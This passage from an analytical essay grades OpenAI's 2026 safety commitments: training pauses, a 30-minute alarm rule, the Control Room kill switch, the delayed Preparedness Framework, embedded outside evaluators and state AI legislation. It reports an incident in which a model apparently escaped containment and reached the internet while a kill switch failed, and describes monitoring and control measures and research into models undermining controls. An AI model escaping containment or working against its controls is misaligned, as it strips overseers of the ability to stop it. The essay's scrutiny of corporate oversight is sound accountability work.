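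A shortage of computing power also makes the cost harder to estimate. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity, and that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If OpenAI could use the idle training computers to serve customers, the pause nine days later cost it less than it seems. The shortage also made monitoring more expensive, because OpenAI could have sold the computing power that monitoring used.

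The pauses may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several senior people working on safety or ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed without the August pause. He told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also saw the pause as a good sign. She argued that a company should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period. Her approach is sensible, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed period because they can't see whether a company has met its own standard.

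### The 30-minute rule

Reasonable people could disagree about whether OpenAI followed its August rule on alarms. If the monitors found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they were "expected to pause the activity". In the 20 September incident, the monitors detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. The work stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

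OpenAI seems to have broken a rule it had announced a month earlier, because keeping models off the internet was one of the main purposes of the new controls. A more lenient reading is possible, as "expected" is weaker than "required" and the deadline applied only to the most serious alarms, which this may not have been at first. There may also have been a technical fault, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch had failed.

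OpenAI has since addressed part of the problem. Its *Control Room*, announced on 9 November, cuts off a model's output centrally, so stopping it no longer depends on whether a researcher built a stop into their own program. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time staff take to decide. OpenAI's system now stops the work automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For other events, a slow decision could still cause a long delay.

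If OpenAI had stopped the work within 30 minutes in September, the last answer in the November column would be "met". Readers would then have good reason to believe the 35-second figure before any outsider had tested it, because the company would have kept its previous deadline under pressure.

### The unfinished framework

People can also disagree about whether OpenAI should have released Astra before it revised the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards as it needed them instead of basing them on rules written in advance. The group also pointed out that the framework was 17 months old, although OpenAI had said it would review the document at least once a year.

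In OpenAI's defence, a safeguard protects the public equally well whether the company describes it in a blog post or a framework. But by waiting, OpenAI lost the chance to set its safety requirements before it knew which product they would delay.

By 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the safety of training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that day, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI resumed training three days later. Its *Safety* news page lists no revised Preparedness Framework among the posts dated between 7 October and 9 November.

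OpenAI promised to revise the framework but gave no date, so it can still say that the work is under way. If it had promised the revision by the end of October, it would apparently have broken its promise.

OpenAI did keep a more specific promise from the same post, to publish a technical report on the Hugging Face attack "in the coming weeks". It published the report eight days later. This is a reason not to assume that the company will neglect the revision, though reporting on a past incident is easier than writing rules that limit future products.

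### Whether anyone at OpenAI can overrule the company

All three promises get "not met" on changes, but a reader could reasonably object by pointing to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it require safeguards and stop a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that the company had not resisted.

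Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee was independent enough. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board. The committee's members worked part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The group also did not know when or why the committee had requested the two delays.

A reader who considers the committee independent could change "not met" to "partly met" for all three promises. An independent committee would make it somewhat less likely that OpenAI could abandon a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the committee had approved a particular change or even discussed it.

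### Employee-like access

Altman's promise of 12 September, made on the day Amodei published his call for a slower pace, did well on the first question because OpenAI had not previously given evaluators employee-like access. In November OpenAI named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which differ in what they can see and publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms unusually clearly. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a few models and their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but it does not pay Transluce. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can disclose which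 requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

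Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought talking to staff mattered because it helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

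Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise with all its evaluators. It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken the promise, because it calls this pilot a "first phase", which it and Transluce intend to follow with a broader assessment in early 2027. The pilot will have been a reasonable first step if OpenAI then gives evaluators the access Altman described, but another narrow pilot would make the strict reading much harder to dispute.

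Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators but said it fell short of Altman's earlier promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September without mentioning that promise. The accord requires less than Altman promised, so the programme can satisfy the accord and still fall short of the promise.

### What the questions miss

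The questions are about commitments, not motives. OpenAI may have paused training because it feared its models, wanted to keep its researchers, or hoped to look responsible before selling shares, and the table would be the same in each case. Readers can therefore agree on the answers more easily, but they can't use them to predict how a company will behave when safety and profit next conflict.

The questions are also of little use when a company asks for something instead of promising it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The request did not oblige OpenAI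 to do anything, so it fails the first question and most of the others don't apply.

Yet the request could lead to something stronger than any promise in the table. If California adopted it, OpenAI could not change the rule alone and might have to pay a penalty for breaking it. OpenAI went further on 9 September, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked for mandatory federal rules and conceded that AI companies "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks. The post also endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. The legislature had already passed them, but the governor could still veto them, so the endorsement may have had some value.

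Most of the questions don't apply to a company that promises nothing. In mid-August Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. A table of that month's pauses would therefore contain several criticisms of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, regardless of which company had been more careful. One remedy is to list what competitors have promised and mark each promise the company hasn't made as "not met" on the first question. Readers would then have to consider the company's reasons for not making those promises, which may be good.

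The questions can also penalise honesty. The worst mark in the November column depends on OpenAI's own report that it took two and a half hours to stop the work in September. If the company had left out that figure, the mark would have been "cannot be known". Readers should not treat that as a better mark, especially when the company has the information and could publish it.
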